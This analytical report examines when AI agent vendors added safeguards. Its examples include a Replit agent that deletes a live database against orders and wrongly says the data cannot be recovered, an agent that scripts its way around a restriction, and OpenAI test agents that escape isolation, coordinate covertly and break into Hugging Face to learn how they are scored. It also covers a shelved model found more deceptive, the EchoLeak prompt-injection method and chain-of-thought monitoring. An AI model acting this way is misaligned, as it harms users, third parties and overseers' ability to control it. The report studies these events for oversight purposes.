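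The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November, lists agent identity and protection against stolen tokens as its two security projects for the current period. The working group for agent identity was still forming, and the roadmap does not list audit trails. The maintainers describe the roadmap as their current thinking and allow for unlisted work. They had moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, but an extension could appear sooner because extensions have their own schedules.

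Delay makes a stricter rule harder to introduce. Developers were downloading the official MCP software more than 400 million times a month by July 2026, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Under a policy adopted that month, the maintainers must wait at least a year after marking a feature as outdated before they remove it. This protects developers from sudden changes, but it also keeps automatic client registration, where Zhou and colleagues found most servers flawed, in the protocol until at least the summer of 2027.

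## Losses and fixes on agent platforms, 2025 to mid-2026

The maintainers of MCP can only publish rules and hope that developers follow them. The vendor of an agent platform runs the software itself, so it can change what its agents can do. How early it acts depends partly on how much warning it gets. In 2025 and early 2026, vendors received many warnings about attackers, but fewer about agents that cause damage during ordinary tasks.

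### Hazards published before anyone was hurt

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability databases, legal records and the press, and merged reports of the same event.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
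|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the field | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Of the 285 responsible disclosures and research demonstrations, 5 involved real harm, compared with 179 of the 202 field attacks and attacker-free failures. In more than half of all the records, someone made a hazard public and nobody is known to have been harmed by it. Researchers who disclose a flaw responsibly usually tell the vendor first, which probably gave many vendors more warning than the public had.

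The contrast partly results from how events become public. Researchers normally test attacks on their own accounts, so their demonstrations rarely have victims, while an agent's mistake seldom makes the news unless it hurts someone. The registry doesn't match each loss with earlier warnings about the same product, so it can't show how many of the 179 losses a vendor could have foreseen.

The counts do not give a failure rate either, because the registry does not show how many agents were in use or how many tasks they carried out. If researchers published another 100 demonstrations, the share of records with realised harm would fall from 38% to 31% without any agent becoming safer. One research website's 75 records already have a similar effect. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 24% involved realised harm, but the figure is 31% without those 75.

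Like other incident catalogues, the registry misses cases where safeguards worked. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that they have a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

### Damage without an attacker

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents to test what had caused them. Their system, ROGUE-AI, collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, of which 199 were suitable for rebuilding. Of these, 72 had caused harm in practice and 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on released products. Many of the demonstrations used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for an AI model in something it reads, such as an email or a web page.

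| | Harm in practice | Demonstrated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 72 | 89 |
| Involved an attacker | 10 | 88 |
| Used prompt injection | 2 | 76 |

Researchers were warning mainly about prompt injection, but most of the harm in this catalogue came from agents that made mistakes on their own. Data loss was the most common result, in 32 of the 72 cases. One assistant deleted more than 200 emails after losing track of an instruction to only suggest deletions.

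The exact share of harm that involved no attacker is uncertain. It is 86% in ROGUE-AI's catalogue, but 42% in the registry if the count is limited to the 81 cases in which a generative agent acted and someone was harmed. ROGUE-AI counts only incidents in which the agent's own choice caused the harm, and it leaves out attack campaigns described in threat reports. Both catalogues may also miss attacks, because thieves don't publicize stolen data the way customers tend to publicize a lost database.

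To test a reported cause, ROGUE-AI builds two offline copies of the same situation that differ only in the hazard the report blames. It then runs agents in both copies several times:

effect of the hazard = share of runs with harm when it is present − share of runs with harm when it is absent

Across five models from four vendors, agents caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, for instance, caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard (18%) and in 1 of 549 without it (0.2%).

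Every situation contained a hazard that had already featured in an incident, so these figures are not failure rates for everyday use. Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of 108 rebuilt situations, but it occurred in only 57 of them in the main runs with the five models. The other reproductions required older or weaker models, or changes to the rebuilt situation.

Filters that look for hidden instructions can't prevent this kind of harm, because it doesn't involve any. When agents had to ask the user before acting, none of the five models caused harm. But the user in these tests was a program that approved only what the task required, and a busy person might approve everything.

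### The deleted database at Replit

People build apps on Replit's platform by describing them to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the business software community SaaStr, had been building an app there for nine days when the agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records on executives and a similar number of company profiles. Lemkin had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered.

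Replit's apps used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. Software companies had long kept the two apart, and Replit's customers had been asking it to do the same. By April 2025 some were complaining that the agent wrote directly to their databases.

Replit was already working on a remedy. In *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, a discussion on Replit's forum, one user told others they could join a test of separate databases and linked to a Replit employee's post about it. That post's ID number dates it to 2 July.

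Replit launched the separation on 21 July as a beta for new apps, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), which condenses the company's blog posts. SaaStr puts Replit's response within 72 hours of the problems, so the deletion probably happened around 18 July. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said staff had worked over the weekend to start introducing the separation, The Stack reported. The earlier test suggests that customers' requests or Replit's own plans began the work and that the publicity mainly hastened the launch, although Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the change as a response to the backlash.

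The protection took longer to reach everyone. Plushcap reports that Replit promised to move existing apps to the new arrangement automatically. On 1 August, Replit (2025) introduced a display that made the two databases easier to tell apart. On 4 December 2025, it moved new test databases to its own infrastructure. According to Replit's documentation, apps on that infrastructure now get a separate live database automatically when their owners publish them, while apps on the older infrastructure get one through a setting.

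According to Replit, the agent can now read live data only through a read-only copy. It can still edit the test database, and Replit applies changes in that database's structure to the live one when the owner publishes the app. A mistake could therefore still reach live data if the owner publishes without checking. Customers can also undo the separation. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one customer found the separation annoying and asked to go back to a single database, and another explained how to connect the live app to the test data.

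ROGUE-AI provides some independent evidence that the remedy works. In its version of the incident, agents have to repair a search function in an app whose tests use the live database. They wiped the live records in about half of their runs. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the records survived all 15 runs. The re-creation isn't exact, because its agents destroy the data by running tests, whereas SaaStr reports that Replit's agent issued destructive commands after seeing empty search results.

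Lemkin recovered his data because Replit already kept backups, a safeguard that greatly limited the damage. The Stack treated the affair as a social media storm, partly because Lemkin had believed the agent's statement about recovery. The agent had lacked access to Replit's documentation on restoring data, but Replit had given it access by 1 August. SaaStr was less satisfied with Replit's plan for a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them, because it would not enforce a ban on changes at other times.

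### The crafted email in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a worker's emails, files and chats. In January 2025 the firm Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending the worker an email with hidden instructions. When the worker later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve the email and follow the instructions. It would then put private data into a web address, and loading that address would send the data to the attacker. The worker didn't have to click on anything in the email.

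Aim told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft attempted a repair in April and found further problems in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft finished the repair before Aim published the flaw on 11 June, about five months after the discovery. Adir Gruss, an Aim co-founder, called that very slow and said part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new kind of flaw to them.

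No victim is known. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected customers, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft had seen no attacks using it. Three days after publication, CISA also recorded no exploitation in the flaw's entry in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database.

As far as anyone knows, Microsoft fixed the flaw before it harmed anyone. It made the fix on its own servers, so customers didn't need to install anything and the flaw can no longer be exploited. But someone may have exploited it before June 2025. According to Gruss, the attack made Copilot hide where its instructions had come from, so a victim might not have noticed.

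Microsoft also had warning before January. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, writes that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. Microsoft had built several protections against them, but Aim found a way past each one. Gruss thinks such flaws will keep appearing until developers redesign agents to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, so the repair closed only one route of attack.

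Microsoft and Replit received different kinds of warning. Aim gave Microsoft a working attack and intended to publish it, so Microsoft had a strong reason to finish the repair. Replit's customers had only described a worry on a forum, which is easier for a company to put off. Security researchers have an established way to report attacks privately, but there is no equally established way to report that an agent might make an ordinary mistake. Tests of agents can also leave out ordinary mistakes. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 security tests, and found that every one involved an attacker.

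### A coding agent launched without internet access

OpenAI released Codex, a coding agent that runs on its servers, on 16 May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the agent had no internet access while it worked, although the system could download code and other software beforehand. Users could not turn internet access on.

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), published the same day, gives the reasons. An agent with a connection might accidentally destroy data in a remote database or send a website so many requests that the site stopped working. It might also follow hidden instructions on a web page and leak the user's code. In OpenAI's tests, the model behind Codex ignored 98% of prompt injections, but the company still cut the connection.

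Two months before the loss at Replit, OpenAI described the risk of accidentally deleting a remote database and built its product to prevent it. This is unusually good evidence of an anticipatory safeguard, although the company was also reacting to known prompt injection attacks on other products.

OpenAI loosened the safeguard after 18 days. From 3 June, users could turn on internet access for a particular project environment and choose which sites the agent could reach. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that this let Codex install and upgrade software packages and run tests that needed outside services. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warning of "complex tradeoffs" and advising users to read about the risks.

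Customers seem to have wanted the change. Blockchain.News' *Codex AI Now Available for ChatGPT Plus Users with Internet Access Control* (2025) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "highly requested" in a post. Later that month the switch disappeared from some accounts, and users complained in *Codex missing internet access controls*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum. One called internet access the only reason to choose Codex over its competitors. As at Snowflake, some customers wanted less protection.

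OpenAI kept the safer setting as the default. In 2026 internet access was still off unless users turned it on, both for cloud tasks and for commands that Codex ran on users' own computers, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access* and its documentation, respectively. But in January 2026 the company turned on web search by default for tasks on users' computers. The search normally uses stored results instead of live pages, which probably reduces the risk of prompt injection but does not remove it.

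Turning off internet access protects people only if the isolation works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The table counts the time to both the Replit and Codex safeguards from the loss at Replit, around 18 July 2025. Codex is OpenAI's product, so the loss happened at another vendor, but OpenAI had described this kind of loss.

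| Safeguard | Stage | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's separate databases | Optional, in a limited test | by 2 July 2025 | −0.5 |
| Replit's separate databases | Default for new apps, in beta | 21 July 2025 | 0.1 |
| Codex without internet access | Compulsory | 16 May 2025 | −2.1 |
| Codex without internet access | Default, after loosening | 3 June 2025 | −1.5 |
| Repair of the Copilot flaw | Compulsory | by 11 June 2025 | negative, with no known victim |

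Replit's lag is only a few days, the shortest positive lag of any default examined so far. But the fix was nearly ready when the loss occurred, so the lag is a poor guide to how quickly a vendor could respond starting from scratch.

### What vendors disclose about their agents

OpenAI published its reasons for restricting Codex, but most vendors publish much less. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey led by the University of Cambridge, examined 30 prominent agents using information available at the end of that year. According to its *Further Details*, developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them and no third-party testing for 23.

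Only four agents, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, had a published safety document about the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Developers often described the safety of the underlying model instead, but a safe model can still do damage if the platform connects it to the wrong database. Leon Staufer, who led the survey, said that without proper disclosures, weaknesses "may only come to light when they are exploited".

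The figures measure disclosure rather than safety, because a vendor that publishes no results may still have carried out tests. The researchers read public documents and, where possible, tried out the products' interfaces, but they did not run experiments. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and developers of only four agents gave substantive replies.

This lack of disclosure also limits any study of timing. If a vendor tested an agent before launch and quietly removed a dangerous feature, there would be no public record of the hazard or the safeguard, and the vendor would look less far-sighted than it was. On the other hand, a vendor could know about a hazard for a year, do nothing, and appear to have been surprised by it.

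### Safeguards put off for performance

People who build agents sometimes recognise a danger but postpone the safeguard. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 builders of software engineering agents from 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed a wider group and received 80 valid replies.

Some teams were reluctant to add safeguards that might make their agents less capable. One interviewee said everyone knew the danger, but teams ignored it to work faster and dealt with problems only after they arose. Another described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts to get around a restriction on broadcasting messages, and eventually succeeded. In a third account, an agent started several thousand helper agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory.

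These accounts show that some builders knowingly wait, but not how many do. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, and the researchers found participants partly through personal contacts. The survey had 80 respondents, but 55 came from Prolific, which recruits participants for studies. All of them built agents for software work, so builders of customer service or payment agents may behave differently.

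Waiting may make commercial sense for these teams, because a customer can see immediately that an agent finishes fewer tasks but may never notice the accident that a safeguard prevented. Anderson made the same point about hidden flaws in ordinary software.

The builders had ideas for safeguards. In the survey, 80.8% rated it effective to enforce important limits outside the model's written instructions, for example by restricting an agent's access or requiring a person's approval. Replit's separate databases work this way, whereas Lemkin's eleven warnings relied on the agent to obey them.

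In the Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) similarly wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. That fairly describes the loss at Replit, where the remedy was decades old. It fits the Copilot flaw less well, because Microsoft had already tried to block such attacks and, if Gruss is right, a lasting solution requires a new design.

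## What agent vendors have built since July 2026, and who asked for it

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, and had meant to keep them off the internet. Over the next four months, NVIDIA and Microsoft announced new controls for agents, OpenAI held back a model, and California sued OpenAI. Much of the vendors' work was under way before the break-in, so the break-in did not prompt all of it.

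### Warnings in May, a break-in in July

Some OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks early. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were accessing the internet and leaving messages for one another, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights on an internal service, and on 4 July their activity made it fail. The security team repaired the service, and the tests resumed. The managers leading that response did not realise the agents had been communicating.

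On 9 July an agent entered a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Two days later agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained some private data and several credentials. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected its tests to the break-in the next day. It disclosed its part on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

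OpenAI then let two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test, whereas OpenAI emphasised attempts to look up solutions. The investigators said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But six days is a short time, and Redwood Research's report of the same title (2026) gives the period they examined as 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the first warnings in May.

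OpenAI already had a safeguard that might have caught the agents. It used automatic monitors to check models' written reasoning (chain of thought) during many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not during these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

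OpenAI switched some protections off because it wanted to know the most its models could do, and the filters that stop customers from using them for attacks would have hidden that. Monitors that only read the models' reasoning probably would not have distorted the measurement.

By 26 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training by reward). If staff can't tell within 30 minutes whether one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

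OpenAI's monitoring rule came 48 days after the first intrusion. After its customers' losses, Snowflake gave itself more than two years to make multi-factor authentication compulsory. OpenAI could move faster because its rule applied to its own researchers, so it didn't have to keep customers' programs running.

### NVIDIA's separate watchdog

NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026. Its software, OpenShell, runs each agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and programs the agent can use. A supervisor program checks every outgoing request against a policy, and OpenShell records what the agent does, according to Mascellino (2026), in *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*.

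An optional second part, Sentry, runs on a separate NVIDIA processor called BlueField-4, so an agent that escaped its sandbox and took over the main processor would still have to get past Sentry. In one of NVIDIA's large systems, BlueField-4 also sits on the only route between an agent and its model. Cutting that route stops the agent, because it can't choose another action without the model. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds, but the agent may do damage before Sentry detects a problem.

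NVIDIA (2026) justified the platform by citing recent reports from several AI labs that agents had broken out of test environments and reached systems that should have been off limits. But OpenShell was already available by 25 March, when Campus Technology's *NVIDIA Intros Open Source Tools for Building and Deploying AI Agents* (2026) appeared, so it may not have been a response to that harm. On 1 June SiliconANGLE (2026) described OpenShell as an early preview. That day NVIDIA (2026) also announced work with Microsoft on Windows, and said that Canonical and Red Hat, which both sell versions of Linux, were integrating OpenShell into their products.

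In an earlier post about OpenShell, NVIDIA gave a different reason, that risks grow as agents extend their own capabilities. So, at least by NVIDIA's account, it first built OpenShell in anticipation of those risks. The break-in may have hastened OpenShell's wider release and certainly gave NVIDIA a better argument for it. BlueField-4 can't have been a response to the July break-in either, since NVIDIA had announced the processor in October 2025, but the Sentry software that runs on it could have been.

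NVIDIA also had a commercial motive. Campus Technology saw the March tools as part of NVIDIA's effort to sell more than chips and servers. OpenShell is free, but Sentry requires certain NVIDIA hardware. More than 100 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, are working with the platform, though this could mean anything from a trial to running every agent inside it.

### Microsoft's suspicious employer

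On 19 October Microsoft announced controls that treat an AI agent like an employee who isn't fully trusted. Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, explains that each agent gets a risk score, which rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. As the score rises, the agent might first lose the ability to change data but still be able to read it. Next, a person might have to approve its more serious actions. At the highest scores, Microsoft's system isolates or stops the agent.

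Another feature gives an agent only the permissions it needs for one task and removes them when the task ends. This would limit the damage from mistakes as well as attacks. An agent asked to summarise a database, for instance, would have no permission to delete it. The risk score is less certain to help with mistakes, because an agent may delete a database in a single step, before its score rises.

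Customers could not use most of this in October. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) noted that Microsoft gave no release dates, and cited a report by the news site GeekWire that the controls were in private preview, a trial for selected customers. Microsoft (2026) moved the risk score to preview at its Ignite conference on 17 November. Microsoft (2026) also announced previews of temporary privileges and ready-made access policies for agents.

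Microsoft's warnings about agents, and the products it built to secure them, came before the break-in. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025), published on 5 November, advised customers to give an agent no more access than its job requires and to monitor everything it does. Two weeks later, Microsoft (2025) presented products for observing and securing agents as answers to questions such as how to keep them from becoming "double agents". One of them, Agent 365, went on general sale in May 2026. Microsoft then extended it, as a preview, to agents on employees' own computers, according to CRN's *Microsoft's Vasu Jakkal On Why AI Agents Need Human-Level Security Controls* (2026).

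The October controls look more like a reaction, but the evidence is circumstantial. Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, warned that agents might collude to reach a goal in ways nobody intended, which is what OpenAI's agents had done in July. Nine days earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had argued in an essay that the most trustworthy system would be "the one that enables us to trust the model the least". A risk score that combines signals from several security products probably takes more than three months to build, so Microsoft may well have started before July and then changed how it explained the work.

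The controls are also expensive. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) ties them to Project Perception, Microsoft's agent-based security system, and to Microsoft 365 E7, a licence that costs $99 per user per month. According to Digital Matters, customers can instead buy Agent 365 with another Microsoft security product. Cheaper business plans include a basic list of a company's agents, but the list doesn't restrict what an agent can do. Microsoft similarly charged extra for its fuller email logs until after the 2023 theft.

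### Amazon, Google and the order of arrival

Amazon and Google added controls for individual agents before July 2026. Amazon had let customers build agents on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, since November 2023. In July 2025, it previewed AgentCore, which includes agent identities and activity monitoring. Replit's agent deleted a customer's database that same week. Google opened its Agent Builder in April 2024 and announced identities for individual agents in November 2025.

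An agent identity is an account that belongs to one agent. Without one, an agent often uses an employee's account or one shared by several programs. A log may then record that a file was deleted but not which agent deleted it, and blocking the account may also lock out the employee or stop the other programs.

| | Microsoft | NVIDIA | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers could build agents | November 2024, preview of autonomous agents | by March 2026 | November 2023 | April 2024 |
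| Agent identity | May 2025, preview | no separate service; OpenShell manages agents' credentials | July 2025, preview; October 2025, general release | November 2025 |
| Permission limits | Temporary privileges: November 2026, preview. Limits based on risk: **announced October 2026, not generally available** | March 2026, early version; September 2026, broad release | December 2025, preview of rules for tool use | November 2025, through the agent's identity |
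| Activity logs | May 2026, in Agent 365 | in OpenShell, broadly released September 2026 | July 2025, preview; October 2025, general release | November 2025, monitoring dashboard |
| Terms | Basic list of agents included in business plans; risk controls sold separately | OpenShell free and optional; Sentry needs NVIDIA hardware | Optional, charged by use | Optional at launch |
| Vendor's reason | Agents can act like untrustworthy insiders; customers' questions | Agents have escaped from tests | Moving agents from trials to regular use | Moving agents from trials to regular use |

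Amazon's and Google's customers could build agents for more than a year and a half before those agents had identities of their own. Microsoft was quicker. Alex Simons of Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID, an identity service for agents, about six months after the company's autonomous agents entered preview. At first the service mainly covered Microsoft's own agents. By November 2026 Microsoft was extending it to agents built with Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Snowflake and others, and expected to finish in December.

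Customers had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 by the time the risk score reached preview. Until then, only the customers selected for the private preview could have used the control that Microsoft now recommends for containing a misbehaving agent, though some of those 50 million agents may have had good protection of other kinds.

The lags depend heavily on which harm they are measured from:

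| Control | Date | Months after the loss at Replit (about 18 July 2025) | Months after the first intrusion by OpenAI's agents (9 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's AgentCore, general release | 13 October 2025 | 2.9 | −8.8 |
| OpenShell, early version | by 25 March 2026 | 8.2 | −3.5 |
| Agent 365, general launch | May 2026 | 9.4 to 10.4 | −2.3 to −1.3 |
| OpenShell, broad release | 28 September 2026 | 14.4 | 2.7 |
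| Microsoft's agent risk score, preview | 17 November 2026 | 16.0 | 4.3 |

All five controls in the table are optional. They all came late if the harm is defined as an agent exceeding its instructions and damaging something, because the first known victim was harmed by July 2025. Three of the five came early if it is defined as agents breaking into another company. The broader definition seems more useful here, because identities, permission limits and logs are meant to deal with both kinds of harm.

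### What customers and insurers want

Customers influenced some of this work. Microsoft (2026) says that customers' "questions, challenges and ideas" have guided Agent 365. Mascellino reported that Salesforce connected OpenShell to its messaging service, Slack, so that employees can approve or reject an agent's request for more permissions. But a vendor announcing a product has an incentive to say that customers wanted it. Contracts would be better evidence, but large buyers seldom publish them.

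The US government could set terms that other buyers of agents would copy, but since January 2026 each agency has decided for itself what security to require from software suppliers.

Insurers can also influence vendors through the terms of their cover. From January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion leaves more of the loss with the company that uses the agent, which gives that company a stronger reason to demand protection from its vendor, but it doesn't require any safeguard. The start-up AIUC demands safeguards more directly, by testing agents against a standard it published in 2025 before it insures them.

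Exclusions also relieve insurers of losses without necessarily shifting them to the vendor. Vendors will come under pressure only if customers can tell which platform is safer, which Anderson thought was difficult, and are willing to switch to it.

### Rules that came before the break-in

California's SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. Since 1 January 2026, it has required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Their plans must cover risks from models used inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

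Six months before the break-in, the law already required companies to plan for roughly this kind of danger. It did not specify which tests a company should monitor or who must be told about a warning, so a company could publish a sensible plan and still leave its monitors off during one kind of test. The law's reporting duty may yet do more, since officials can compare incidents across companies, as regulators do with data breaches.

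California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). According to OpenAI's own timeline, an internal team had seen disallowed internet access 44 days before the first intrusion, which is relevant to whether the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI could reply that the agents used flaws nobody knew about, and that the people who saw the early signs could not have predicted an attack on another company.

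The lawsuit came too late to have prompted the monitoring rule OpenAI announced in August or the products launched in September and October, although fear of being sued may have played some part. It could affect later decisions. If a court makes OpenAI pay for foreseeable harm to outsiders, every AI vendor will bear a larger share of the losses it causes and will have less reason to delay safeguards.

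European rules have been slower to take effect. The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and makers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since 2 August 2025. Its rules on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Those rules require automatic logging and human oversight, two of the controls that agent vendors now sell. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most systems, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

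The Commission had a practical reason, because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. But vendors learned almost nine months before the deadline that it might move. A vendor planning to build logs just in time for August 2026 could reasonably put the work off. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers some agent software, also begin only in December 2027.

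The US agency NIST asked companies in January 2026 how to secure agents and began an initiative on agent standards in February. Before NVIDIA's launch, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned that agents can have broad access and act too quickly for people to notice unexpected behaviour. These bodies can advise vendors on good protection, but vendors may ignore them. Standards work also depends on companies describing their needs, as the MCP maintainers found when they left users to define audit trails.

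### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

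This is the clearest recent case of a vendor acting before harm occurred. Customers never received the model, so it could not hurt them or the people whose records they hold. OpenAI gave up an early release in a competitive market. The tests looked for a general fault rather than one known attack. A model that strays outside its task could delete a database or break into another company.

It is harder to tell how far OpenAI acted on its own forecast. In August it said it was strengthening safeguards because of the break-in at Hugging Face and because of the capabilities of its coming model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Only the second reason is a forecast, since the first is a lesson from Hugging Face's loss. After July, OpenAI also knew that another incident would bring it far more blame. Its decision came early for anyone Astra might harm, but after an earlier model had already harmed Hugging Face.

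Shelving the model was also an easier decision than most in this history. The delay was short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. No customer had built anything on the shelved model, so none had to rewrite a program. Withdrawing a model that customers already depend on would cause the same kind of disruption that delayed safer defaults at Amazon and Snowflake. A vendor can therefore act most easily before release, if its tests can find the problem and its managers will accept the result.

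### Outsiders with a view inside

Outsiders normally have to trust the company's account of such tests, but two AI developers have begun to change this. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared these staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports.

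In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

The Decoder reports that after the break-in METR called for independent investigations in which researchers could run the models involved, read complete records and interview staff. The arrangements resemble what METR asked for, so they are partly a response to a request from an organisation that is neither a customer nor a regulator. SB 53 doesn't require outside assessors, so both companies did more than the law requires.

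Assessors already working inside a company could shorten the time between a warning and a response. One OpenAI team had seen the agents misbehave in May, and another team restarted the tests in July without understanding what that misbehavior meant. Someone with access to both teams and no stake in the schedule might have made the connection. But an assessor limited to an agreed scope might never have looked at those tests, and OpenAI's own staff missed the connection even though they had full access.

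The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because examiners work for a regulator and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic at the company's invitation. An assessor who depends on an invitation may hesitate to publish something damaging, even if the company can't veto it, and the company could restrict access after an unwelcome report. METR published its findings on the July break-in on the same day as OpenAI's own account, which is a good sign. A harder test of an assessor's independence will come when it finds a serious problem in a model that its host is about to release.
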